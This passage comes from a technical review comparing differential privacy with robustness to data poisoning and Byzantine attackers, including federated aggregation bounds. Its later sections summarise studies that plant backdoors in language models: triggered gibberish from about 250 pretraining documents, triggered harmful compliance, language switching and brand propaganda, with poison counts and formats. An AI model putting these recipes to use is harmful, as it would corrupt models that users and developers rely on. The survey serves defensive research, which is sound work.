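When δ = 0, no number of poisoned records can bring the expected cost to zero, but with a positive δ, the lower bound on that cost reaches zero after enough records. For an attacker who starts at the highest possible cost, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this happens at 116 records.

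Neither d nor the size of the dataset appears in these formulas. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee for ten records is the same whether the model is small or huge, and whether there are a thousand honest records or a billion. Group privacy therefore limits the damage from a given number of poisoned records, whatever fraction of the dataset they make up. Scale does affect how well the model works at a small ε, because the noise can ruin the model unless the developer has enough data.

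### Making a private median

*Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) was the first paper to connect the two fields. Robust statistics had long studied estimators, such as the median, that a few extreme values cannot move far. Dwork and Lei proposed using these as a starting point for private estimators.

The obstacle is that even a median can be fragile on unusual data. Suppose 500 people report 0 and 501 report 100. The median is 100, but if one person switches from 100 to 0, it drops to 0. Robustness guarantees can exclude such data by assumption, but differential privacy must hold for every dataset.

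Dwork and Lei's solution, Propose-Test-Release, first tests whether the data are fragile. For the median, the algorithm divides the number line into bins and counts how many records would have to change before the median left its bin. It adds noise to this count to keep the test private too. If the noisy count is below about (log n)² + 2, which is about 50 for 1,000 records, the algorithm gives no answer. Otherwise it publishes the median plus noise on the scale of the bin width.

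A later method, the inverse-sensitivity mechanism, which *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy* (2020) analyses, uses this kind of count to choose the answer itself:

1. For each candidate answer, find the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to return it. This number is the candidate's score.
2. Give each candidate the weight e^(−ε · score / 2).
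3. Pick an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The mechanism is private because changing one record changes each score by at most 1. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. A candidate's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

For example, suppose 1,001 people report their ages in whole years from 0 to 100. Of these, 21 are aged 40, 490 are younger and 490 are older, and each age close to 40 has 20 people. The median is 40. To raise it to 41, at most 500 people may be younger than 41. At present 511 are, so 11 records would have to change. With ε = 0.5, the mechanism gives these probabilities:

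| Published median | Records that must change | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1 | 88.6% |
| 39 or 41 | 11 | 0.064 | 5.7% each |
| 38 or 42 | 31 | 0.0004 | 0.04% each |
| 37 or 43 | 51 | 0.000003 | 0.0003% each |

Without an attack, the answer is off by more than one year in 0.08% of runs. If an attacker replaces ten of the youngest people with ten of the oldest, the chance of publishing 41 rises to about 43%, but the chance of being off by more than one year rises only to 0.3%. This is far below the 11% that group privacy, the mechanism's general guarantee, would have allowed.

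With the 500 zeros and 501 hundreds, one changed record can produce any median from 0 to 100. Every candidate then has a score of 0 or 1, so the mechanism picks almost at random. The answer is useless but still private, because only accuracy depends on the data in this construction.

### Private averages in many dimensions

The same recipe works for answers that consist of many numbers. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, 2024) and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (*From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, 2023) independently proved that it turns any robust estimator into a private one. Using the recipe requires knowing how much error the estimator makes at each level of corruption, but not how the estimator works.

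However, the robust estimator must withstand more corruption as d grows. Suppose the answer is a vector of d numbers with a length of at most R, and treat two answers as the same if they are within α of each other. There are then roughly (R/α)^d different answers. A bad answer with score s has a tiny weight, e^(−εs/2), but there are so many bad answers that together they can outweigh the good ones. The good answers outweigh the bad ones only when s exceeds about (2d/ε) · log(R/α). If the robust estimator still has an error of at most α after that many records have changed, the private version has an error of at most 4α, with high probability. For d = 1,000, R = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the estimator must withstand about 18,000 changed records.

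Hopkins and colleagues work out what this means for a standard problem, finding the mean of a d-dimensional bell curve with a spread of 1 in every direction. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithms, an error of at most α takes

n ≈ d/α² + d/(αε) + (d log R)/ε

records. Even without privacy, the first term is necessary, because a sample never matches the population exactly. The other two are the cost of privacy. For d = 1,000, α = 0.1 and R = 1,000, the formula gives these numbers:

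| ε | Needed without privacy | Extra for privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 17,000 | 117,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 169,000 | 269,000 |
| 0.004 | 100,000 | 4.2 million | 4.3 million |

Privacy adds only 17% to the data requirement at ε = 1, but multiplies it by 43 at ε = 0.004, the level that limits the factor for 250 records to e.

All three terms grow in proportion to d, so for a fixed α, ε and R, the proportion of extra data that privacy requires is no larger in a million dimensions than in a thousand. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' lower bound also requires data in proportion to d, but estimating a population mean accurately, as Hopkins and colleagues do, takes that much data even without privacy. The lower bound is for the average of the people in the dataset, where there is no sampling error. Developers usually care about the population, because they want the model to work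 on new text.

Hopkins and colleagues' estimator is also robust. If a small fraction η of the records is corrupt, the error rises from α to about α + η, ignoring logarithmic factors. For this one problem, then, a single method is accurate in high dimensions, private and resistant to poisoning.

It also runs in polynomial time, unlike the basic recipe, which has to search through possible datasets to score each candidate and has a number of candidates that grows exponentially with d. Hopkins and colleagues replace the exact score with one that a computer can find by convex optimisation, using a technique called sum of squares. Theirs is the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem that needs close to the minimum amount of data and satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0. However, a polynomial-time algorithm can still be far too slow for a billion parameters.

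### Why rare failures make a private method robust

The bound e^(kε) · P₀ can still be useful for large k if P₀ is small enough. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) turns this into a general theorem. The theorem considers an estimator that is private with δ = 0 and gives a bad answer (off by more than α) on clean data with probability β.

1. After an attacker changes k records, group privacy limits the probability of a bad answer to e^(kε) · β.
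2. If k = log(1/β) / (2ε), then e^(kε) equals 1/√β.
3. The probability of a bad answer is therefore at most √β.

An estimator with ε = 0.1 that fails once in a million runs on clean data can thus tolerate 69 poisoned records and still fail at most once in a thousand. The theorem guarantees almost nothing for an estimator that fails a third of the time on clean data. At the same ε, five poisoned records could raise its failure rate to as high as 55%.

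Programmers usually make a randomised algorithm more reliable by running it many times and combining the answers. With private data, every run leaks a little more, so the algorithm has to be reliable in a single run. Under the basic accounting rule, twenty runs at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 2.

A positive δ limits the number of tolerated poisoned records to about log(1/δ)/ε, however small β is. With VaultGemma's values, this limit is about 11 records, close to the 13 at which the δ term reached 1.

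Tolerating a fixed fraction of poisoned records requires an extremely small β. With a million records, ε = 1 and 1% poison, the derivation above requires β to be about e^(−20,000). A very small β need not require much more data, because the full version of Hopkins and colleagues' formula adds log(1/β) to d in the first two terms, so lowering β to e^(−d) at most doubles them. If the term d/(αε) dominates the data requirement, an estimator with β = e^(−d) tolerates a corrupted fraction of about α. No estimator can do much better, because corrupting a fraction α of the records is enough to cause an error of about α.

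Many fast private algorithms are not reliable enough to benefit. Georgiev and Hopkins compare two methods for estimating a mean vector in which only s of the d entries are not zero. A simple, fast method needs about s² · log(1/β) / (α²ε) records, while a slower one based on sum of squares needs (s² + log(1/β)) / (α²ε). In the fast method, every gain in reliability multiplies the data requirement, so the tolerated fraction never exceeds about α²/s². With s = 100 and α = 0.1, that is one record in a million. The slower method can make log(1/β) as large as s² while only doubling its data, and then tolerates about one record in 200. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

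The theorem also applies when the privacy unit is a person with many records. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) is about estimating how common each of K categories is. If the corrupted people are a small enough share of the total, a private method that fails with probability around e^(−K) tolerates about K/ε of them, however many records each supplies.

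Highly reliable private methods are robust, so they are subject to any limit on robust methods. One such limit applies to testing whether the entries of d-dimensional data are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Without privacy or poisoning, the test needs a number of records proportional to d, but this rises to d² if a constant fraction of the records may be corrupt. Georgiev and Hopkins show that a private test with a very low failure probability also needs about d² records. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, this is a million records instead of a thousand.

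### Limits of the equivalence

Asi and colleagues combined the two directions into an equivalence. Consider estimating a single number that lies in a known range, with a small chance of failure. The smallest error that an ε-private method can achieve is then the same, up to a constant factor, as the smallest error of a method that resists a corrupted fraction of about

log(n) / (nε)

With a million records and ε = 1, that is 14 corrupted records, or 138 at ε = 0.1. Researchers in robust statistics usually aim to tolerate a fixed fraction of corrupted records, such as 1%, which would be 10,000 records here. So at ordinary privacy levels, we can conclude little about large-scale poisoning from the equivalence.

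The result also weakens in high dimensions. When d numbers are estimated, the proof allows the two errors to differ by a factor of roughly d, which matters little for three numbers but makes the result useless for a billion. Hopkins and colleagues avoid this gap for several standard problems, including estimating the mean of a normal distribution, but they also found a problem where the general recipe requires more data than necessary. When every coordinate of the mean has to be accurate to within α, the α-dependent part of the number of records the recipe needs is about d/(αε). At ε = 1, a more careful analysis of the same mechanism lowers this to about d^(2/3)/α.

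Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, studied how dimension affects the influence of a few records. They asked how far an estimate moves when a fraction η of the records changes. For a median of bell-curve data, one changed record out of n moves the estimate by only about 1/n, much less than its normal sampling error of 1/√n. In d dimensions, any estimator of the mean with near-optimal accuracy must sometimes move by at least about

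η + √(ηd/n)

With a million dimensions and 100 million records, 100 of them changed, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is 0.0001. The second term is larger because of the dimension, but it is only a thousandth of the sampling error of 0.1. The second term also doesn't require an attacker, since swapping in 100 new honest records has the same effect. Iverson and colleagues believe that researchers do not yet understand all the connections between this measure and differential privacy.

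Fast algorithms may also have to accept more error than slow ones. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, used the robust-to-private recipe for problems where the analyst starts with some knowledge of the likely answer. In a typical case, the best estimate without privacy is a slightly shrunken average of the data. An exponential-time private algorithm can get within about d/(εn) of it, ignoring logarithms. Their polynomial-time algorithm has an additional error of

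d^(3/4) / (ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4))

With d = 1,000, n = 100,000 and ε = 1, the slow algorithm's error is about 0.01, and the fast one's additional error is about 0.03. Chen and colleagues give evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better if its failure probability must be as low as e^(−d), the reliability that made private methods robust. The evidence covers only algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, so it is not a full proof, but researchers use this class to predict what efficient methods can do. Both errors are smaller than the sampling error of 0.1, so in this example a developer who only wants the population mean would lose little accuracy by using the fast algorithm.

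All these accuracy results assume that honest records are independent draws from a well-behaved distribution, often a bell curve. Real text is much messier, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues object. The privacy guarantee still holds if the assumption is wrong, but the accuracy guarantee does not, and the robustness that comes with rare failures may be lost too.

These proofs are even further from applying to neural networks. The recipe would have to score every possible model by the number of training records that must change to produce it, and nobody can do that for a network with billions of parameters. DP-SGD instead computes thousands of noisy averages, each at a point that depends on the earlier ones, and no theorem shows that the resulting network has an exponentially small chance of being bad. Even a bound on average error would not rule out a backdoor.

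Group privacy, however, applies to any private training method and any outcome, including a backdoor in a neural network. Suppose a model trained on clean data had a one-in-a-billion chance of giving the attacker's desired response to a particular trigger. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, an attacker with 138 poisoned records could raise that chance to at most 0.2%. At about 200 records, the bound would exceed 1 and no longer limit the attacker. The developer would also have to know that the chance without poisoning was so low, and testing this directly would mean training billions of models.

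## Proofs that they conflict when participants do not trust the server

Privacy and robustness start to conflict when participants do not trust the server. Participants then add noise to what they send, and this noise hides attackers as well as honest people's data.

Suppose 90 honest participants and 10 attackers send vectors to a server, and each honest participant adds noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The attackers estimate the honest average, shift every coordinate of it by σ in a harmful direction, and all send the result. Their vectors are about as far from the honest average as the honest vectors are, so the server cannot identify them by distance. If the server averages all 100 vectors, the attackers move each coordinate of the result by 0.1σ, about as much as the honest noise does by chance. But the honest noise mostly cancels over many steps because it is different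 each time, while the attackers always push in the same direction. After 100 steps, the attackers have moved each coordinate by 10σ, compared with about 1σ from the noise.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that attacks of this kind defeat every aggregation rule that processes each step separately, including the median and the trimmed mean. If f of the n participants are attackers, then in the worst case an error proportional to (f/n) · σ² remains however long training lasts. In their analysis, σ comes from the randomness of small batches, and privacy noise makes it larger.

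Karimireddy and colleagues propose using momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its own recent gradients. A common momentum coefficient of 0.99 shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 14. It does not shrink a constant bias that attackers add, so the attackers become easier to detect. The method only works if the same participants are malicious throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method can remove the error if attackers can take over different participants at every step.

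### The 2021 warning about large models

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, asked what happens when honest participants add privacy noise and the server uses a standard robust aggregation rule. The usual way to prove that such a rule works was to check that

(spread of the honest vectors) / (length of the true gradient) ≤ k

where k depends on the rule and on the share of attackers. One of the most tolerant rules, minimum-diameter averaging, takes the average of the n − f vectors that lie closest together. Its k is about 3.2 when 10% of participants are attackers.

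Privacy noise adds a spread proportional to √d/(bε), where b is the number of examples in each participant's batch and ε is the privacy loss per step. To keep the ratio below k as the model grows, the batch size must grow with √d, or the share of attackers must shrink as 1/√d. For the image classifier ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that each participant would need batches of more than 5,000 examples, which they call clearly impractical. The constants in their proof make the condition even stricter. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ per step, a batch of 5,000 satisfies it only if fewer than 1.8% of participants are attackers, and tolerating 10% requires a batch of about 31,000.

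They tested a much smaller model, a logistic regression with 69 parameters that detects phishing. Five of the 11 participants were attackers. With batches of 50, the model learned well under attack alone or with privacy noise alone, but noticeably less well with both. With batches of 500, this problem disappeared. The conflict therefore appeared even in a tiny model, but more computation could overcome it.

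The conclusion about large models was too pessimistic, because the condition is sufficient for a rule to work but not necessary. In a follow-up, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that no rule can satisfy the condition throughout training if participants add any privacy noise. As a model approaches its best parameters, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so the ratio of noise to gradient grows without limit. The condition also applies to each step separately, so it does not account for noise that cancels out over many steps.

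The follow-up only requires the condition to hold while the gradient is longer than some threshold. Training then provably gets close to a good model but may stop improving there. The guarantee still weakens as d grows and strengthens with larger batches. In tests on small images of clothing, with 79,510 parameters and 15 participants, each participant needed batches of at least 1,000 to match what private training without attackers achieved with about 50. With six attackers and the strongest privacy setting (ε = 0.05 per step), accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500, compared with 84–85% without noise or an attack. But some runs reached reasonable accuracy while violating even the relaxed condition, further evidence that the theory overstated the difficulty.

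The 2021 work also proves, without relying on this condition, that the training error on convex problems can grow in proportion to d once participants add noise. This growth is not evidence of a conflict with robustness, because the worst case in the proof is a hypothetical rule that always picks an honest participant's vector. The attackers therefore have no influence, and the factor of d comes from the privacy noise alone.

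### Three costs in one formula

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, separated the cost of combining the two properties from the cost of each alone. In their setting, n participants hold m records each, and up to f of the participants are attackers. The server follows the protocol but may try to learn private information from the messages it receives. Everything an honest participant sends must satisfy (ε, δ)-DP over the whole of training, with a single record as the privacy unit. The error is the amount by which the model's average loss on honest participants' data exceeds the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that in the worst case this error is at least

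d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

where G² measures heterogeneity, as the average squared distance between one honest participant's gradient and the average of them all.

**The privacy term, d/(ε²nm²),** is the error that privacy adds when everyone is honest. To derive it, Allouah and colleagues suppose that all n participants hold the same dataset, so the server receives n noisy reports on it. Privacy losses from repeated reports add up roughly as √n, so together the reports are about ε√n-private. The known lower bound on error for one private dataset of m records is d/(ε²m²), and replacing ε with ε√n gives the privacy term.

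**The joint term, (f/n)/(ε²m²),** is the extra error from requiring both properties. The proof gives f participants data consisting only of −1s, one participant unknown data, and everyone else only +1s. The server cannot tell whether the −1s come from attackers or from honest participants with unusual data. To be accurate in either case, it has to estimate the unknown dataset fairly well, but differential privacy limits how accurate that estimate can be.

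**The heterogeneity term, (f/n) · G²,** is the error that robustness adds even without privacy. It arises because attackers can pass as honest participants with different data. No amount of extra data per participant removes it.

The ratio of the joint term to the privacy term is f/d, so with 100 attackers and a million parameters, the joint term is one ten-thousandth of the privacy term. The joint term matters for small models with many attackers, but in a large model the privacy term alone is far larger.

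The table gives the three terms for 1,000 participants, 100 of them attackers, with G = 1.

| Term | 1,000 records each, ε = 0.002 | 1 million records each, ε = 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy, 100 parameters | 0.025 | 0.00000004 |
| Privacy, 1 million parameters | 250 | 0.0004 |
| Privacy, 1 billion parameters | 250,000 | 0.4 |
| Joint, any number of parameters | 0.025 | 0.00000004 |
| Heterogeneity, any number of parameters | 0.1 | 0.1 |

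We cannot take the largest numbers literally. In the proof of the privacy term, records have length 1, so a server that ignores the data and outputs zero has an error of at most 1. The theorem also applies only to methods with an error below (f + 1)/(100(n − f)), which is about 0.0011 here. Where the formula gives more than this, we can conclude only that no method has an error below about 0.0011. The theorem requires G to be at least 1, so the heterogeneity term is larger than the joint term whenever εm is above 1, as it is in both columns.

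The condition on ε is extremely narrow. The theorem requires

ε ≤ 1 / (4 · √(2n · ln(m + 1)))

For 1,000 participants with 1,000 records each, this means ε ≤ 0.0021, and for a million participants, ε ≤ 0.00007. By comparison, VaultGemma was trained at ε ≤ 2. The proof needs this condition to keep the combined privacy loss small in the step that uses n copies of a dataset. Allouah and colleagues say that another proof technique would remove the condition but give a slightly weaker bound. They do not carry out that proof.

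They also give an algorithm whose error matches the formula up to a logarithmic factor on smooth, strongly convex problems, for any ε up to ln(1/δ), or about 11.5 for δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 1, with 1,000 participants holding 1,000 records each, the privacy term for a million parameters is 0.001, or about 0.01 with the logarithm. So at ordinary privacy levels the added error can be small, as long as the privacy guarantee only has to protect single records.

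Protecting all of a person's data together is much harder. If each person's data count as one record, m is 1 and the setting becomes local DP. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) gives the privacy term for this case as d/(ε²n). With d = 1 billion parameters and ε = 1, reducing this term to 0.01 requires 100 billion participants, more than the number of people alive. With a trusted trainer, the corresponding bound is d/(ε²n²), which requires only about 316,000. Both figures are for worst-case data, and real gradients may use far fewer than d dimensions.

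### Finding attackers by the direction they share

The algorithm that achieves the bound is called SAFE-DSHB. At each step, honest participants clip and average the gradients of a batch, add noise, and update a running average, which they send to the server. The server then combines the vectors by a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA):

1. List every possible group of n − f participants.
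2. For each group, find the direction in which its vectors are most spread out, and calculate their variance in that direction. This number is the top eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix.
3. Choose the group with the smallest such number, and average its vectors.

This works because attackers can move the average far only by pushing in a common direction, which increases the variance there. Privacy noise is spread over all directions. With 900 honest participants and a million parameters, even the direction with the most variance has only about a thousandth of the noise's total variance. A group with attackers who push hard therefore stands out, although every individual vector is very noisy. Attackers who push gently may remain in the chosen group, but do limited damage. With 100 attackers among 1,000 participants, the squared distance between SMEA's output and the honest average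 is at most 0.56 times the honest vectors' largest variance in any direction.

A coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately rather than comparing directions, so attackers can shift every coordinate by a small fraction of the noise without standing out in any of them. Over a million coordinates, these shifts add up to a long vector. The guarantee for this rule therefore depends on the total variance over all coordinates, which is d times the noise variance in one coordinate. This multiplies the joint term by d, making it f times the privacy term instead of f/d times. With 100 attackers and a million parameters, the joint term grows from a ten-thousandth of the privacy term to 100 times the privacy term. The guarantee for the geometric median has the same extra factor. These are upper bounds, so the two medians may do better against real attacks, but the choice of rule matters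 more as models grow.

SMEA is far too slow for large systems. It has to check 35 groups when 3 of 7 participants are attackers, and 17 trillion when 10 of 100 are. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, the computation for each group also grows with the cube of d.

They tested the method on the phishing problem with 69 parameters, using 7 participants, of whom 3 were attackers. They tried four attacks, including one in which attackers swapped the labels on their own data. Accuracy was around 80% at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75% at ε = 0.19, though a bit lower under one attack. Under some attacks, the final training loss matched that of private training without attackers. A faster rule called Filter did about as well. The results show that the method can resist a large minority of attackers at strong privacy settings, but we can learn almost nothing from a model with 69 parameters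 about how it would work at scale.

### Error on new data

Allouah and colleagues' formula measures error on the training data. A model's error on new data also includes the generalisation error, which is the difference between its loss on new data and on the training data. Noise often reduces this difference because it prevents a model from fitting individual records too closely. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) shows that when attackers are present, increasing the noise first raises the generalisation error and then lowers it.

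They study a version of SAFE-DSHB without momentum and ask how much the final model's loss can change if one honest record changes. If no single record matters much, the generalisation error must be small. For convex problems, they prove an upper bound on this change that is proportional to

1 / ((n − f)m) + √κ + √κ · (σ/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f))

where σ is the privacy noise, C is the largest possible length of a gradient, and κ measures how easily attackers can influence the aggregation rule. Under SMEA, κ is roughly proportional to f/n. Without attackers, κ is zero and the noise has no effect on the bound. With attackers, the bound grows with both the noise and the model's size.

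Differential privacy separately guarantees that changing one record changes the expected loss by at most e^ε − 1 + δ times the largest possible loss. This limit is uninformative when ε is above about 0.7, but it approaches zero as ε and δ do. Since both limits apply, the generalisation error can rise with the noise at first but must eventually fall.

Boudou and colleagues construct an attack that explains the turning point. The attackers know every honest record except one. They watch the noisy messages for a while and try to work out whether that record is in the data (membership inference). If they decide that it is, they start pulling the model in a chosen direction, gently enough that SMEA keeps their vectors. That one record then has a large effect on the final model.

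More noise lets the attackers pull harder without standing out, but it also makes the record harder to detect. While privacy is weak, they can still detect it reasonably often, so extra noise mainly helps them. Once privacy is strong, membership inference rarely works and the attack fails. The change happens around ε = √ln(1/δ), ignoring constants. For δ = 10⁻⁵ this would be about 3.4, but the theorem only guarantees that the attack's effect declines below some unspecified ε less than 1. Boudou and colleagues say that practical privacy budgets usually lie on the weak side, where more noise strengthens the attack.

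The proof that noise must hurt in the weak regime applies to SMEA with full batches. It assumes that f/(n − f) lies between a fixed minimum and one half, which means attackers make up at least a fixed share of participants but less than a third. A second version covers shares between a third and a half. The number of parameters, d, must also stay within fixed multiples of the number of honest participants, so the theorem does not cover a few hundred organisations training a model with billions of parameters. The upper bound does not need this restriction on d.

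Boudou and colleagues ran experiments with 7 participants and usually one attacker, who searched for the most damaging vector at each step. Each honest participant had 200 records. They trained logistic regressions on artificial data and on MNIST digits, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They tried nine noise levels, the highest 256 times the lowest. By their formula, with δ = 10⁻⁵, these correspond to values of ε from about 27 down to 0.1.

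In both logistic regressions, the generalisation error rose roughly in proportion to the noise and then fell. The non-convex CIFAR-10 network behaved broadly similarly, but its results were harder to interpret. Individual runs varied widely, so the pattern only became clear after averaging over many datasets and random seeds. On the artificial data, Boudou and colleagues also compared models with 12, 25 and 50 parameters. Under weak privacy, the error grew with the number of parameters, though not at the √d rate in the bound. Adding a third attacker also raised the error sharply, and greater heterogeneity made models generalise less well.

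The improvement under strong privacy doesn't mean the model becomes more accurate. A model that ignores its training data has zero generalisation error because it does equally badly on that data and on new data. Heavy noise can close the gap between training loss and loss on new data while making both worse.

### Giving the server less to see

All these results assume that the server sees each participant's message and that each message must be private on its own. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency* describes several ways to relax that assumption, which can reduce the noise. In one, a trusted intermediary shuffles the messages so that the server does not know who sent which, and each participant then needs much less noise for the same privacy guarantee. In another, honest participants share random numbers that the server does not know, and use them to add noise that partly cancels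 when the server combines the messages.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) presents CafCor, an algorithm that uses shared random numbers. CafCor is much more accurate than local DP and nearly as accurate as training with a trusted server, even if the attackers collude with the server. Its aggregation rule avoids SMEA's search through every group, but according to Allouah and colleagues its computing time still grows with the cube of d, and the experiments do not go beyond small images of clothing. It is not known whether CafCor's accuracy is the best possible under its trust assumptions.

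Encryption also reduces the noise that participants need to add, because the server can combine updates without reading them, but it is slow. One system that Allouah and colleagues describe calculates a trimmed mean entirely on encrypted updates. With 9 participants and 713,000 parameters, one aggregation took more than two minutes, 110 times as long as an encrypted average without protection against attackers. When the server used only some of the participants at each step, the time fell to 39 seconds with little loss of accuracy.

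## Experiments on poisoning at different model sizes

Several groups have tested how real language models respond to poisoning as they grow. None of them trained with differential privacy.

### Dilution or faster learning

Until recently, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text) assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data, so the attacker has to supply more documents. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters gets 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion gets 260 billion. If poisoned documents are 1,680 tokens long, the attacker needs about 7,000 of them to make up 0.1% of the smaller model's data and 155,000 for the larger model.

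But larger models also learn from fewer examples, including poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues report that Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. However, Bowen's group poisoned the data for later training stages. In pretraining, the amount of clean text grows with the model, which counteracts the larger model's ability to learn from fewer poisoned documents.

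### 250 documents at every size

To find out which effect is stronger, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran each of these 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, which gives the 72 models.

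Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token. Gibberish has a much higher perplexity than ordinary text. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

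With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The poison rate for 250 documents was 22 times lower in the largest model than in the smallest, yet this made no clear difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

In the other runs, model size and the amount of text grew together, so greater vulnerability in larger models could have offset dilution of the poison by clean text. The extra runs with half and double the text changed only the amount of clean text, over a fourfold range, and the attack still worked about equally well. Dilution must therefore be weak, at least over that range. This is plausibly because clean text never contains the trigger, so its gradients do little to change how the model responds to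 the trigger.

Group privacy gives no useful limit on the effect of 250 poisoned documents at VaultGemma's ε, so an experiment is needed to find out whether DP-SGD stops this attack.

Souly and colleagues then tested the language-switching backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published its intermediate versions. They resumed training from the halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Attack success was again similar across poison rates once the models had been trained on the same number of poisoned sequences. The amount of clean text the model had been trained on beforehand also made no difference. With the same learning rate, four batches of pure poison were enough for a high success rate whether training resumed from step 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of a 143,000-step run.

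The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned sequences in total when poison filled a large part of each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the behaviour, and packing the poison into fewer batches means fewer of these updates. A real attacker whose documents are scattered across the web would not have this problem.

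The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that came with a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. They also planted the switch to German in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times more data requires only about five more poisoned examples, though they caution that other formulas would also fit.

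The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. In GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack needed 20 at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at a rate 16 times lower. The figure of 250 worked for one simple behaviour under one set of training choices, so it is not a universal threshold.

### When the poison rate stays fixed

An attacker may prefer to change a model's ordinary answers, without any trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this with short questions and answers that praised one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and kept the poison rate the same at every size. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement in favour of the promoted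 rival than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 52% and 55%.

At a poison rate of 0.1%, the score rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. At 0.001%, it rose by 3 points in the smallest model and 11 in the largest. Larger models therefore look more vulnerable to light poisoning, but at a fixed rate the largest model also saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest, because it trained on 20 times as much text. The table compares models that saw nearly the same amount of poison, with the amounts calculated from model size and poison rate.

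| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

When the amount of poison is nearly equal, an elevenfold difference in model size changes the result by less than two points. Larger models seem more vulnerable mostly because they were trained on more poison, which fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. The results at 0.1% are probably flat because even the smallest model had seen enough poison for the effect to level off.

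### Damage to overall quality

Souly and colleagues gave a backdoored Pythia model seven standard tests, and its scores were all within one percentage point of the clean model's. Making a model worse at everything takes far more poisoned data than adding a backdoor.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage in models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. Their poison consisted of chat exchanges in which the reply was either random characters or French text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same size and training budget, and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. If p is the poison rate (they write it as ε), the increase was approximately

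Δ ≈ C · p^a

C sets the overall level of damage, and a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. At the end of the planned training, both were higher in larger models. These two changes work against each other, because p is less than 1 and a higher exponent makes p^a smaller. The larger model therefore suffers more when p is above

p* = (C_small / C_large)^(1 / (a_large − a_small))

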